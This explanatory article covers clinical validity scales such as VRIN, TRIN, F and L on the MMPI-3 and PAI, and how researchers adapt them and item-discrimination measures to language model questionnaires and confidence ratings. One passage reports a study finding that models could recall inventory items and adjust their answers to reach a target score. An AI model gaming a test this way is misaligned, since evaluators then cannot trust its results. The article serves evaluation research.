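# Applying clinical validity scales and item discrimination to language model outputs

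## How the MMPI-3 and the PAI check whether answers can be interpreted

A validity scale is a score on a psychological questionnaire that shows whether a psychologist can interpret the other scores. Clinicians have used such scales since the 1940s because some people skip items, answer at random, agree with everything, or describe themselves as sicker or healthier than they are. Researchers now run the same kinds of check on language models. When a model fills in a personality questionnaire, chooses an option on a benchmark question or states how confident it is, its output may depend more on the format of the question than on the content.

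Two self-report inventories for adults show how the clinical checks work. Each is a long list of statements that people judge as descriptions of themselves. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) has 335 statements to mark true or false. The *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Manual for Administration, Scoring, and Interpretation* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020) lists 52 scales. Ten are validity scales, and the other 42 are substantive scales, which cover matters such as low mood, ideas of persecution, substance abuse and shyness. The Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI), which the psychologist Leslie Morey published in 1991, has 344 statements and four answer options, from "false, not at all true" to "very true". *The Inconsistency of Inconsistency Scales* (Nikolova, Hendry and colleagues, 2012) reports that the PAI's 22 scales share no items and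 that four of them are primary validity scales.

A score on any of these scales is supposed to reflect what the items say, but it also reflects the person's response style, which is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item says. *Response Sets*, an encyclopedia entry by Messick, describes people who reliably guess when unsure, favor the extreme options, choose "uncertain", or agree. Messick calls all of these "response sets" and keeps "response style" for habits that last and also appear outside tests, while other authors treat the terms as equivalent. The habit of agreeing is called acquiescence. It is one kind of directional response bias, which is a preference for one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of content.

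The effect of acquiescence on a score depends on keying. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. Suppose a sociability scale has ten forward-keyed items like "I look for company". Somebody who marks "true" for every item gets 10 out of 10 and looks very sociable. If five of the ten are reverse-keyed ("I avoid parties"), the same person gets 5 and looks average. Balanced keying removes the bias from the score, but the 5 still doesn't reflect how sociable the person is, and a psychologist who sees only the total can't tell. Validity scales are designed to detect such cases. The *MMPI-3 Interpretation Worksheet* from Pearson (2019), the test's distributor, sorts these scales into three families: answers unrelated to content, over-reporting (claiming more problems than one has) and under-reporting (claiming fewer).

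### Pairs of items that expose random and fixed answers

The simplest check on the MMPI-3 is Cannot Say (CNS), a count of unscorable answers. The next three scales use pairs of items. Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) measures random answering, True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) measures fixed answering, and Combined Response Inconsistency (CRIN) measures both together.

An invented example shows why it takes more than one score. Take ten pairs of statements with similar meanings, such as "I sleep well most nights" and "I rarely have trouble falling asleep", and ten pairs with opposite meanings, such as "I enjoy crowds" and "Crowds make me want to leave". Scatter the forty statements through a long questionnaire. Then compute three numbers:

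- V, the number of similar pairs that the person answers differently (true–false or false–true);
- D, the number of opposite pairs with the answers true–true, minus the number with false–false;
- C, the number of contradictory pairs of either kind.

Someone who answers each item by tossing a coin will contradict themselves on about half of the similar pairs, so V will be about 5. On the opposite pairs, they will answer true–true about a quarter of the time and false–false about a quarter of the time, and these cancel out in D. Someone who answers "true" to every item will contradict themselves on every opposite pair but on none of the similar pairs.

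| Way of answering | V (like VRIN) | D (like TRIN) | C (like CRIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the items, slips once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 on average | 0 on average | 10 on average |
| "True" to everything | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| "False" to everything | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Reads half the pairs, tosses a coin on a quarter, marks "true" on a quarter | 1.25 on average | +2.5 on average | 5 on average |

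Answering by coin flip would produce a D of +10 about once in a million tries, so V and D together clearly separate random answering from yea-saying. C does not separate the two, but it is useful in the last row, where a person has drifted between answering habits. There, V and D reach only a quarter of what fully random or all-"true" answering would give, while C reaches half.

The PAI has a shorter version of the same check. Nikolova and colleagues describe its Inconsistency scale (ICN) as ten pairs of items, five that call for matching answers and five that call for opposite ones. When Morey developed the test, he chose the pairs whose items were most strongly related. Each pair covers a different topic, such as anxiety or drug use, so the total measures contradiction rather than any one topic. The PAI's Infrequency scale (INF) instead uses odd single statements that nearly everyone answers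 the same way, whatever their mental health. A person who keeps giving the unusual answer is probably not reading the statements.

### Claiming too many problems, or too few

Checking for contradictions does not detect a person who reads every item and gives a consistently false picture, so the MMPI-3 has seven further scales for this purpose. The raw score on each is the number of items the person answers in the keyed direction. Some researchers have used the scale names L, Fp and RBS for indices of language-model confidence, which measure other things. The right-hand column below follows Ohio University's *MMPI-3 Interpretive Worksheet*.

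| Scale | Answers that raise it | What a high score puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| F, Infrequent Responses | Answers rare in the general population | All substantive scales |
| Fp, Infrequent Psychopathology Responses | Answers rare even among psychiatric patients | All substantive scales |
| Fs, Infrequent Somatic Responses | Bodily complaints rare among medical patients | Somatic scales |
| FBS, Symptom Validity Scale | Bodily and cognitive complaints that lack credibility | Somatic and cognitive scales |
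| RBS, Response Bias Scale | Exaggerated memory complaints | Cognitive scales |
| L, Uncommon Virtues | Claims to moral virtues that few people claim | Low scores on substantive scales |
| K, Adjustment Validity | Claims to be unusually well adjusted | Low scores on substantive scales |

F, Fp and Fs each count answers that are rare in a different reference group. A person with severe schizophrenia may honestly report experiences that almost nobody in the general population reports, which raises F. Honest answers are less likely to raise Fp, because psychiatric patients rarely give the answers it counts. A high F with an ordinary Fp therefore suggests real and serious illness, while a high Fp is harder to explain that way. *Innovations in Performance and Symptom Validity Assessment* (Whiteside, Basso and colleagues, 2025), a set of workshop lectures, notes that the early validity scales were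 meant to detect people who feigned or hid psychiatric illness. Newer scales such as FBS and RBS target exaggerated physical and cognitive symptoms, which matter more in injury and disability claims. The PAI's Negative Impression scale (NIM) mixes overly bleak self-descriptions with bizarre, improbable symptoms.

L is the scale whose purpose is easiest to recognize. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* gives an example from the MMPI-2 version: "I do not always tell the truth". Someone who answers "false" is claiming to always tell the truth, which hardly anyone does. K is less obvious and includes items about how much criticism hurts. The PAI's counterpart is Positive Impression (PIM). Most L items on the MMPI-2 count toward the score when the answer is "false", so a person who marks "false" for every item gets a high L score even without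 meaning to claim any virtue.

### Choosing items that discriminate

Item discrimination is how well an item separates respondents who are high on the measured quality from those who are low. One common measure is the item-rest correlation, the correlation across respondents between the score on one item and the total on all the others:

$$r_i = \mathrm{corr}\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big)$$

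The sum leaves out item *i* because an item always correlates with a total that contains it. Take four people whose totals on the other items are 2, 4, 6 and 8. If their scores on the item are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the correlation is 0.89. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0 give a correlation of zero, and the item adds noise. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give −0.89, which usually means somebody keyed the item backwards.

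Item response theory, the branch of statistics that models each answer separately, expresses the same property as the slope of a curve. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a person with ability θ gives the keyed answer is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *b* is the item's difficulty (the ability at which the probability is one half) and *a* is its discrimination. By convention θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Set *b* to 0 and compare two items. With *a* = 2, a person at θ = +1 gives the keyed answer with probability 0.88 and a person at θ = −1 with probability 0.12. With *a* = 0.3, the figures are 0.57 and 0.43. A single answer to the first item tells an examiner a good deal about which of the two people gave it. The second item is little better than a coin.

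Both measures depend on whether an item agrees with the rest of the test. The original MMPI used an outside criterion instead. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley, at the University of Minnesota, gave a large pool of statements to patients with known diagnoses and to people who were not patients, and kept for each scale the items that the two groups answered differently. This method, called empirical keying, selects items more for the groups they separate than for their content. Comparing the wrong groups therefore produces a scale that measures the wrong thing. Ben-Porath and Tellegen explain that because the original comparison group contained no patients, many items separated patients of any kind from everybody else. As a result, the eight clinical scales all reflected the same general unhappiness, correlated too highly with one another, and predicted diagnoses poorly.

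The choice of comparison group also matters for F and Fp, which are built from answers that are rare in a particular group. A recent scale for the PTSD Checklist uses the same approach. The checklist has twenty items, one for each symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder, rated from 0 to 4. Whiteside and colleagues recount that Shura and colleagues looked for items that fewer than 10% of a mixed group of veterans, and fewer than 20% of the veterans with PTSD, rated highly. Six items met both conditions. The second condition, like Fp's psychiatric reference group, keeps people who really have a disorder from appearing to fake it.

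RBS came from a different comparison, between people who failed performance validity tests and people who passed them. These are memory tests so easy that most people with real impairments pass. Roger Gervais and colleagues built the scale in 2007 from data on people with disability claims, keeping the existing MMPI-2 items that the two groups answered differently. This links a questionnaire scale to behavior, but the link is weak. Whiteside and colleagues report that a similar PAI scale accounted for about 11% of the variance in scores on one such memory test among 553 patients, and for 0.2% in the subgroup with attention or learning disorders. They advise clinicians to use both validity scales and performance validity tests, and not to substitute one for the other.

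### T scores, norms and cutoffs

A raw count of 6 on F means nothing until one knows how many such answers other people give. Test makers therefore convert raw scores to T scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference group, the normative sample:

$$T = 50 + 10 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{mean of the sample}}{\text{standard deviation of the sample}}$$

On a hypothetical 20-item scale where the sample averages 1 rare answer with a standard deviation of 1.25, a person who gives six rare answers scores T = 50 + 10 × (6 − 1)/1.25 = 90, even though six is fewer than a third of the items. The MMPI-3 uses this linear formula for its validity scales. Its substantive scales use uniform T scores, which adjust the shape of each scale's distribution so that a given T score marks about the same percentile on every scale.

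The meaning of a score depends on who is in the normative sample. The first MMPI's sample consisted almost entirely of White, working-class, rural Minnesotans in the 1930s, with eight years of schooling on average. For the MMPI-3, a research firm tested 3,400 people across the United States in 2017 and 2018. Ben-Porath and Tellegen selected 810 men and 810 women from this group for the English-language sample, matching it to census projections.

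A cutoff is the T score at which an examiner starts to treat a result as a problem. On the substantive scales, examiners usually apply this to scores above 64, as *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* notes for the MMPI-2-RF, the version before the MMPI-3. Validity cutoffs vary much more, because each is a compromise between missing invalid profiles and rejecting valid ones. Nikolova and colleagues cite Morey's finding that a cutoff of 64 on the PAI's ICN scale flagged 83.8% of profiles that a computer had filled in at random, but that 16.4% of clinical patients also scored above it. The PAI manual sets the ICN cutoff at 73, which fewer than 4% of patients or community members reach. Other researchers have proposed 80 for prisoners.

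A cutoff that suits one population can harm people in another. Whiteside and colleagues describe 17 patients with an early form of Alzheimer's disease, confirmed by biological markers. Half of them failed a standard performance validity test, and clinicians had earlier labelled a quarter of them malingerers. The test worked as intended, but its cutoff was meant for patients with a different illness.

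### Why validity comes first

Examiners read the validity scales before the rest of the profile, and the Ohio University worksheet says not to interpret the rest if the profile is invalid. They check for inconsistency before over-reporting and under-reporting because random answers can look like over-reporting. On the imaginary 20-item scale, a person who answers by tossing a coin gives 10 rare answers, while an honest person gives about one. The coin-tosser's T score would be 122, and an examiner who looked only at that score would conclude that the person was faking severe problems.

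Burchett, Dragon and colleagues (2016), in *'False Feigners'*, measured how often this happens. They took four samples of MMPI-2-RF answers, removed protocols that were already invalid, and replaced a growing share of the remaining answers, from none to all, with random answers, "true" or "false". The substitution affected F, Fp, Fs, RBS and L, but not FBS or K. The most vulnerable scales were short, with rare answers and many items that score on "true", and reached the cutoff with only a small share of their items. Screening with VRIN and TRIN removed most of the spoiled protocols, though a small but meaningful percentage of the rest still looked like deliberate exaggeration on Fp and Fs.

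According to the University of Minnesota Press' *MMPI-2 Training Slides* (2015), an Fp above 100 indicates intentional over-reporting only if the inconsistency scales, VRIN and TRIN, are both below 70. If F is high and Fp is below 70, the likelier explanations are severe illness, distress or unintentional exaggeration.

### Accuracy in experiments and in clinics

The clearest evidence comes from simulation studies, in which researchers tell some participants to lie. *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting* (2025) randomly assigned 484 students and online participants to answer honestly, over-report or under-report. The fakers' mean scores on the relevant validity scales were 1.04 to 4.87 standard deviations higher than the honest group's. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a randomly chosen faker would outscore a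 randomly chosen honest participant about 77% of the time at the smallest gap and almost always at the largest. Faking also distorted scores on the substantive scales, so it was worth detecting.

However, these participants were not patients. It is easier to tell a feigner from a healthy student than from someone with severe depression, which is what the scales are meant to help clinicians do.

*Interpreting the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI) validity scales* (2025) reports how often 36,830 US veterans who took the PAI between 2008 and early 2024 exceeded the cutoffs on 18 validity scales, including supplementary ones. Depending on the scale, 10.1% to 29.9% of the veterans exceeded the cutoff for over-reporting, 0.4% to 7.5% the cutoff for under-reporting, and 3.4% to 4.5% the cutoff for answers unrelated to content. Over-reporting was most common in disability clinics, where a worse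 score may bring a pension. It was least common in assessments before surgery, the only setting where under-reporting was not rare. This pattern matches the incentives, which is some evidence that the scales measure what they are meant to. The percentages are not rates of lying, because nobody knows which of these veterans were exaggerating, and the over-reporting rate depends heavily on which scale is used.

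Even when an index's error rates are known, a flag doesn't establish that a particular person exaggerated. For one index on the PTSD Checklist, Whiteside and colleagues report that a cutoff of 63 flagged 47% of the exaggerators in a group of compensation claimants and 10% of the rest, with exaggerators identified by another validity test. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 people exaggerate, the index flags 94 of them and 80 honest people, so 54% of those flagged are exaggerating. If only 50 exaggerate, the figure falls to about 20%.

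Scales with the same purpose on different tests can also give different results for the same person. Nikolova and colleagues studied 1,741 prisoners and people in court-ordered drug treatment who took both the PAI and the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, which has its own inconsistency scale of 40 item pairs. ICN marked 3% of the scorable protocols as invalid, while the other scale marked 16%. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in attention, since everyone took the PAI in the first session and the other test in the second, when they could have been less attentive. But ICN has only ten pairs and a lenient cutoff, so passing it is weak evidence that the same person answered anything else carefully.

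### Do response styles distort scores much?

Psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about how serious a problem response styles are. By the early 1960s several of them, including Messick, attributed a large part of the variance on personality questionnaires to response style, mainly acquiescence and socially desirable responding (choosing the answer that makes the respondent look good). If they were right, the MMPI measured how people answer questionnaires as much as it measured their mental health.

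Two works from 1965 disputed the importance of acquiescence. Leonard Rorer's "The Great Response-Style Myth" pointed out that different measures of acquiescence barely correlated with one another, which they should if agreeing were a general habit. Jack Block rebuilt the MMPI scales with equal numbers of items keyed "true" and "false", so that acquiescence could no longer push a score up or down. The same two main dimensions appeared in the data, so acquiescence could not have produced them. Peabody, in *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, concluded that agreement bias was a major factor on questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes, which used ambiguous items and scored all of them in one direction, but not on the MMPI. Peabody interpreted this bias as a response to uncertainty, and Messick also thought that acquiescence operates mainly when the respondent lacks knowledge or the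 item is vague.

Desirable responding proved harder to dismiss because it is hard to define. According to Messick, people who give desirable answers may be trying to look good, may really have desirable qualities, or may sincerely think too well of themselves. If they really have those qualities, correcting for desirability removes part of the trait being measured.

The later dispute was about whether validity scales do any good in practice. If they do, two things should be visible in a regression of some outside criterion *y* (a clinician's rating, say) on a questionnaire score *x* and a validity score *v*:

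$$y = b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 v + b_3 x v$$

If *v* is a suppressor, including it makes *x* a better predictor. If *v* is a moderator, *b*₃ is not zero, and *x* predicts the criterion less well among people with suspicious validity scores. In 2000, Piedmont and colleagues tested for suppression in two samples and found that controlling for most validity scales did not improve prediction. In 2010, Robert McGrath and colleagues reviewed 41 studies, nearly all testing for suppression or moderation, and called the support for validity scales weak. They made a partial exception for random and careless answering, where a few studies showed better prediction after a correction.

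Nikolova and colleagues object that the review by McGrath's team excluded every simulation study, the kind in which the scales do best, and that none of its studies on careless answering involved offenders. Martin Rohling and colleagues argued in 2011 that the review had missed relevant evidence and had treated results for under-reporting scales as if they also counted against over-reporting scales. Morey, in *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, argues that moderation is a poor test of a validity scale, and that the available studies show moderation anyway. McGrath's team left simulations out because people whom a researcher tells to fake may not behave like people who fake for money. But researchers seldom know who faked in a field study, as they do in a simulation.

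Some of the disagreement arises because invalid answers can have little effect on a correlation. Suppose a questionnaire score correlates 0.40 with a criterion among people who read the items and zero among people who answer at random. If 4% of the sample answers at random, with about the same mean and spread of scores as everyone else, the overall correlation is 0.38. Removing those people raises it by only 0.02. A reviewer could fairly call that negligible, even though each of the removed profiles was worthless. The moderator test can also miss over-reporting entirely. If every exaggerator's score rises by the same 15 points, the scores still rank them correctly against one another and *b*₃ stays at zero, but an examiner who compares the scores with a cutoff will diagnose some of them with illnesses they do not have.

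## What carries over from human test-takers to language models

When a psychologist gives the MMPI-3, one person answers the items in order and remembers some of their earlier answers. The psychologist then uses the manual to compare that person's scores with a known sample. An evaluator testing a language model has to choose what counts as the respondent, how to present the items, and which group to compare the scores with. The same model can pass or fail a validity check depending on those choices.

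### Who counts as the respondent

The simplest choice is to treat each model as one respondent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models, giving them no character to play and setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. They counted different sizes of the same model as separate respondents because developers train each size separately. They argue that a model's default behavior matters most for its actual use, but they leave open what an individual model is.

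An evaluator can also give a model a persona, a description of a person to answer as. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) surveyed 263 Lithuanian employees with 68 questions about their work, then had 37 models answer as 100 of them, using profiles that listed details such as age, education and job. Within a single questionnaire, the real employees' answers had a standard deviation of 1.19, and the models' only 0.79. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.81, a statistical method without a language model scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

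A hundred personas on one model are a poor substitute for a hundred people because they share that model's habits. A check on one persona can't show whether a narrow range of answers comes from the persona or from the model. The wording of the role matters too. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) includes one instruction to simulate a typical human and another to answer with whatever corresponds to the item in a language model's own case. A statement like "I sleep well" calls for different answers under the two instructions.

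The last possibility is to treat each sampled run as a respondent, which makes the sample look much larger than it is. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 items to 25 models 30 times each. That makes 750 completed questionnaires, but scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. The usual formula for clustered samples, with *n* models, *m* runs per model and a correlation of ρ between runs, gives the number of independent respondents that the data are worth:

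$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{25 \times 30}{1 + 29 \times 0.965} \approx 26$$

Contreras accordingly weighted the runs so that each model counted once.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring noise. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had 10 models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness and morality, five times each. They split the rating of word *i* by model *j* on run *k* into parts:

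$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, τ is the models' shared reaction to the word, β is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, ι is its particular reaction to that word, and ε is noise. Separating ι from ε requires more than one run. On average, shared reactions accounted for 32.1% of the variance and particular reactions for 16.9%. General tendency and noise accounted for the remaining half.

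*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that nine models answered so consistently over five administrations that each model could be identified from its answers. This consistency doesn't prove that the models respond to the content of the items, because a respondent who marks "true" for every item is also perfectly consistent.

### Fresh contexts or one long questionnaire

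An evaluator can present each item in a new conversation or keep the earlier questions and answers in view. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements on seven older models, using a 120-item personality inventory. In one test, each model took the inventory three times with the answer options in different orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same score on all three runs for 12% of the items in new conversations and 59% with its earlier answers in view. Keeping earlier answers in view also changed the personality profiles, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. *CAPE* attributes the added consistency to the earlier answers serving as examples for the later ones.

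A check for contradictions within a single conversation may miss a model's inconsistency across fresh conversations, because the model continues the pattern already in the conversation. A model's answers can also drift during a long conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing patients were very stable from one conversation to the next, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs. But when the conversation continued through nine neutral exchanges, symptom scores rose for four of the five models.

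Inconsistency scales detect lapses of attention partway through a test, among other things, when they are used with people. Giving a model each item in a fresh context removes this source of inconsistency. The last item is presented under the same conditions as the first, so a contradiction must come from the wording, the answer format or random sampling. Meyer and colleagues tested models with and without fresh contexts, and their main result held both ways. If a score is meant to describe a chatbot in use, the arrangement closer to that use is better.

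### What to compare a model with

For the MMPI-3, Pearson offers comparison groups from mental health, medical, forensic and public safety settings, and a tool clinicians can use to build others. No one has an equivalent for language models, and each substitute has a drawback.

A match between a model's scores and human norms means little. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that average human scores on a common personality test range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced scale scores 3.0, which is within that range.

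A pool of models can replace the norm group. *MindShift* (2025) computes means and standard deviations from 41 models answering under many personas, and Contreras standardizes scores within the 25 models tested. A score then shows how a model compares with the others in its pool, and it changes as developers release new models. The models in a pool are also related to one another. Contreras grouped the questionnaire items into five factors and repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models at a time. Most of the structure remained, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor had a similarity of 0.611 to the original, below the 0.95 that counts as equivalent.

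A model's score can be typical of its own family but high compared with a wider group of models. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether 20 models' confidence tracked the correctness of their answers. After each answer, the model chose to keep or withdraw it. The L rate measured the share of errors on which the model stayed confident. Four Gemini models had L rates from 0.864 to 0.958, with a mean of 0.908. Within that family, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 0.900 would give it a T score of about 48, close to the average of 50. In a hypothetical wider pool with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, its T score would be 70, two standard deviations above average. Cacioli recommends making both comparisons.

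Some checks need no comparison group. Cacioli's screen flags any model that withdraws at least half of its correct answers, regardless of how other models behave. This threshold is easy to interpret, but it isn't based on an estimate of how much harm mistakes do in practice.

To find out whether an experience changed a model, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose comparing it with an identical copy that did not have the experience, tested repeatedly under the same conditions. For this question, the copy is a better baseline than any norm. Psychologists can't copy a patient, so they must rely on population norms or on whatever they know about the patient's earlier life.

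### The argument that the transfer is structural

Cacioli argues for borrowing validity checks because a true–false questionnaire and a series of keep-or-withdraw decisions both produce binary answers to separate items. In both, a single habit can determine most of the answers, so it makes sense to look for that habit before interpreting any score.

This reasoning does not refer to motives or inner states. Cacioli compares it to signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers. The theory's measure of sensitivity, *d′*, applies to any detector that must separate signals from noise. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), an earlier paper whose results the corrected paper replaces, gives the example of a random number generator that nearly always outputs "keep". Its output is useless as a confidence signal, and we can show this without assuming that the generator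 has a personality.

A validity check borrowed from clinical testing helps only if it includes all the parts that make it effective in the clinic. Cacioli's earlier rules tested for fixed and inverted answering but had no counterpart to VRIN, the MMPI-3's check for random answering. In simulations, those rules passed about half of the runs in which a policy kept 80% of its answers at random. After Cacioli added a requirement that confidence measurably track correctness, 2% or 3% of such runs passed.

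### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a model's decision to keep an answer is the output of a trained policy, not a self-report. There would then be no self-report to validate, and the screen would show only that different models have different policies. Cacioli accepts the premise but denies that it matters, because a policy that keeps nearly every answer, right or wrong, doesn't help anyone filter out errors.

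That reply works well for confidence, because an answer key shows which answers were right, but less well for personality questionnaires, which have no key. If a model agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", an evaluator can conclude that its answers don't describe how anxious it is. If it agrees with one and rejects the other, it passes this consistency check, but the evaluator still doesn't know what its answers describe. For people, decades of research connecting questionnaire scores with diagnoses and behavior help show what their answers describe.

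Sühr and colleagues press this point further. They compare a personality score for a language model to the reading from a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, where the device returns a number but there is no pulse. Their formal version begins with the usual model of a questionnaire item:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The answer *X* depends on a baseline α, the trait ξ and noise ε. The loading λ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. A test has measurement invariance between two groups if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers in both. Suppose an item's loading is 0.8 among people and 0.1 among models. A difference of 0.4 points in the average answer would then correspond to half a unit of the trait in people and four units in models, if models have the trait at all. Invariance can also fail between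 models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt meant to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

This objection invalidates some borrowed checks but not others. Agreeing with both a statement and its opposite is a contradiction for any respondent. But F and Fp count answers that are rare among people, and a model that accurately denied having a body could give many such answers without exaggerating. The lack of norms and independent respondents is a serious problem when comparing models, but it hardly affects a check on whether a single model's confidence tracks its own errors, because the observations in that check are items rather than respondents.

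Unknown causes are a harder problem. Clinicians want to know why a profile is distorted. The training slides from the University of Minnesota Press distinguish people who invent symptoms from those who exaggerate real ones, and both from people who over-report unintentionally because they are very distressed and want help. For language models, Cacioli does not determine whether training, reasoning mode or how the questions are asked produces a given response style. The test software may also have entered a default value that the model never produced, a cause with no human counterpart.

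A model may also reproduce what its training text says about how people answer. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories of traumatic events and fell after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a *person* would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was only continuing the text plausibly. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none had ruled out the second explanation.

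Validity scales are not much help when a model's answers follow its training text, because those answers can still be consistent and fully responsive to what each item says. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used inventories, and found that models could recall items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score, much as a person who had studied the test manual could.

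Clinicians have one check that can give strong evidence of faking without norms. On a memory test with two options per question, somebody who remembers nothing should get about half right, so a score far below half suggests the person knew the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), a pilot on small models, did not find such below-chance scores in its main test.

### What the borrowed names now mean

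Cacioli's confidence measures keep the names of MMPI-3 scales because related papers already use those names, but the measures have little else in common with the scales. In the table, "doubts" means that the model withdraws its answer.

| Name | On the MMPI-3 | For a model's confidence | How far it has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Claims to uncommon virtues | L rate: share of errors on which the model stays confident, a false-positive rate | Far. It needs an answer key, and no item concerns virtue |
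| K | Claims to be unusually well adjusted | Share of errors on which the model bets that it was right | Far, for the same reasons |
| F | Answers rare in the general population | How often the model doubts its answer on items where at least 85% of models keep theirs | Least. It still counts rare answers, but rare among models |
| Fp | Answers rare even among psychiatric patients | Fp rate: share of correct answers that the model doubts, a false-negative rate | Far. No reference group remains |
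| RBS | Memory complaints, from items that separated people who failed performance validity tests from people who passed | RBS contrast: doubt rate on correct answers minus doubt rate on errors, which equals minus Youden's *J* | Far. A formula replaces the selected items |
| TRIN | Same answer to both items of a pair with opposite meanings | Share of the commonest response | Partway. It still looks for fixed answering, but without item pairs |

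Youden's *J* is a standard measure of how well a yes-or-no test works. Here it is the share of correct answers the model keeps minus the share of errors it keeps. It is 1 when the model keeps every correct answer and no errors, and 0 when its confidence is uninformative and it keeps equal shares of both. The RBS contrast reverses the sign, so a positive value means the model keeps a smaller share of its correct answers than of its errors.

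The changed version of TRIN can produce a warning about a model whose confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, keeps those 95 answers and withdraws the other five, its most common response makes up 95% of the total, the level at which Cacioli's screen records a warning. The warning therefore never decides the verdict, and the MMPI-3 avoids the problem by using item pairs.

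Clinical research on L or RBS therefore does not support the L rate or the RBS contrast, and the clinical cutoffs do not apply to either measure.

### Two meanings of discrimination

The word "discrimination" also has two uses in this literature. Item discrimination is about how well one question separates strong models from weak ones. Confidence discrimination is about how well one model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. An invented example with four models and four questions shows the difference:

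| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right, kept | right, kept | right, kept | right, kept |
| Model B | right, kept | right, kept | wrong, kept | right, kept |
| Model C | right, kept | wrong, withdrawn | wrong, withdrawn | wrong, withdrawn |
| Model D | wrong, kept | wrong, kept | wrong, kept | wrong, kept |

We can find the item discrimination of question 2 by reading down its column and ignoring the confidence. Models A and B got it right, and C and D got it wrong. The totals for A, B, C and D on the other three questions are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the item-rest correlation is 0.89, which makes question 2 a good item for ranking these models.

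Confidence discrimination is calculated across a row. Model C got only one question right, but it kept that answer and withdrew the others. Its item sensitivity, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness, is 1, and its AUROC is also 1. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random error, with ties counting as half. Model B got three questions right and kept every answer, so its confidence is constant and its AUROC is 0.5. Models A and D have no AUROC because A made no errors and D gave no correct answers.

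Choosing questions with higher item-rest correlations would improve the ranking of the four models, but it would not make model B's confidence better at separating its correct answers from its errors. Estimating item discrimination requires many models, preferably unrelated ones, and the estimate can change when the set of models changes. Confidence discrimination can be estimated for a single model, but only if the model makes enough errors, which the most accurate models often don't on a test of a few hundred questions.

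## Running the MMPI's own validity scales on a language model

The most direct way to apply the clinical checks is to have a model answer the MMPI and score the test's published validity scales. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) did this with GPT-3.5, then the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. *MindShift* (2025) did it with dozens of models, most of them open-weight. Both used the MMPI-2, the 1989 edition, which has 567 true-or-false statements.

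### From the test booklet to a T score

Chatbots in 2023 tended to answer personal questions by stating that they were AI models without feelings. Speed therefore first asked GPT-3.5 to pretend it was not an AI model, then typed in the statements one at a time, which took more than three and a half hours. It was never clear whose answers these were. When asked, GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it had made up a persona from positive human traits, and sometimes that it was answering as a human would.

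*MindShift* gave models a text to complete. Each prompt opened with a few first-person sentences about an invented character, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising. The prompt then quoted one MMPI statement and ended just before the character's reported answer of "true" or "false". The model filled in the answer at temperature zero, without seeing any other item. This format also works for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

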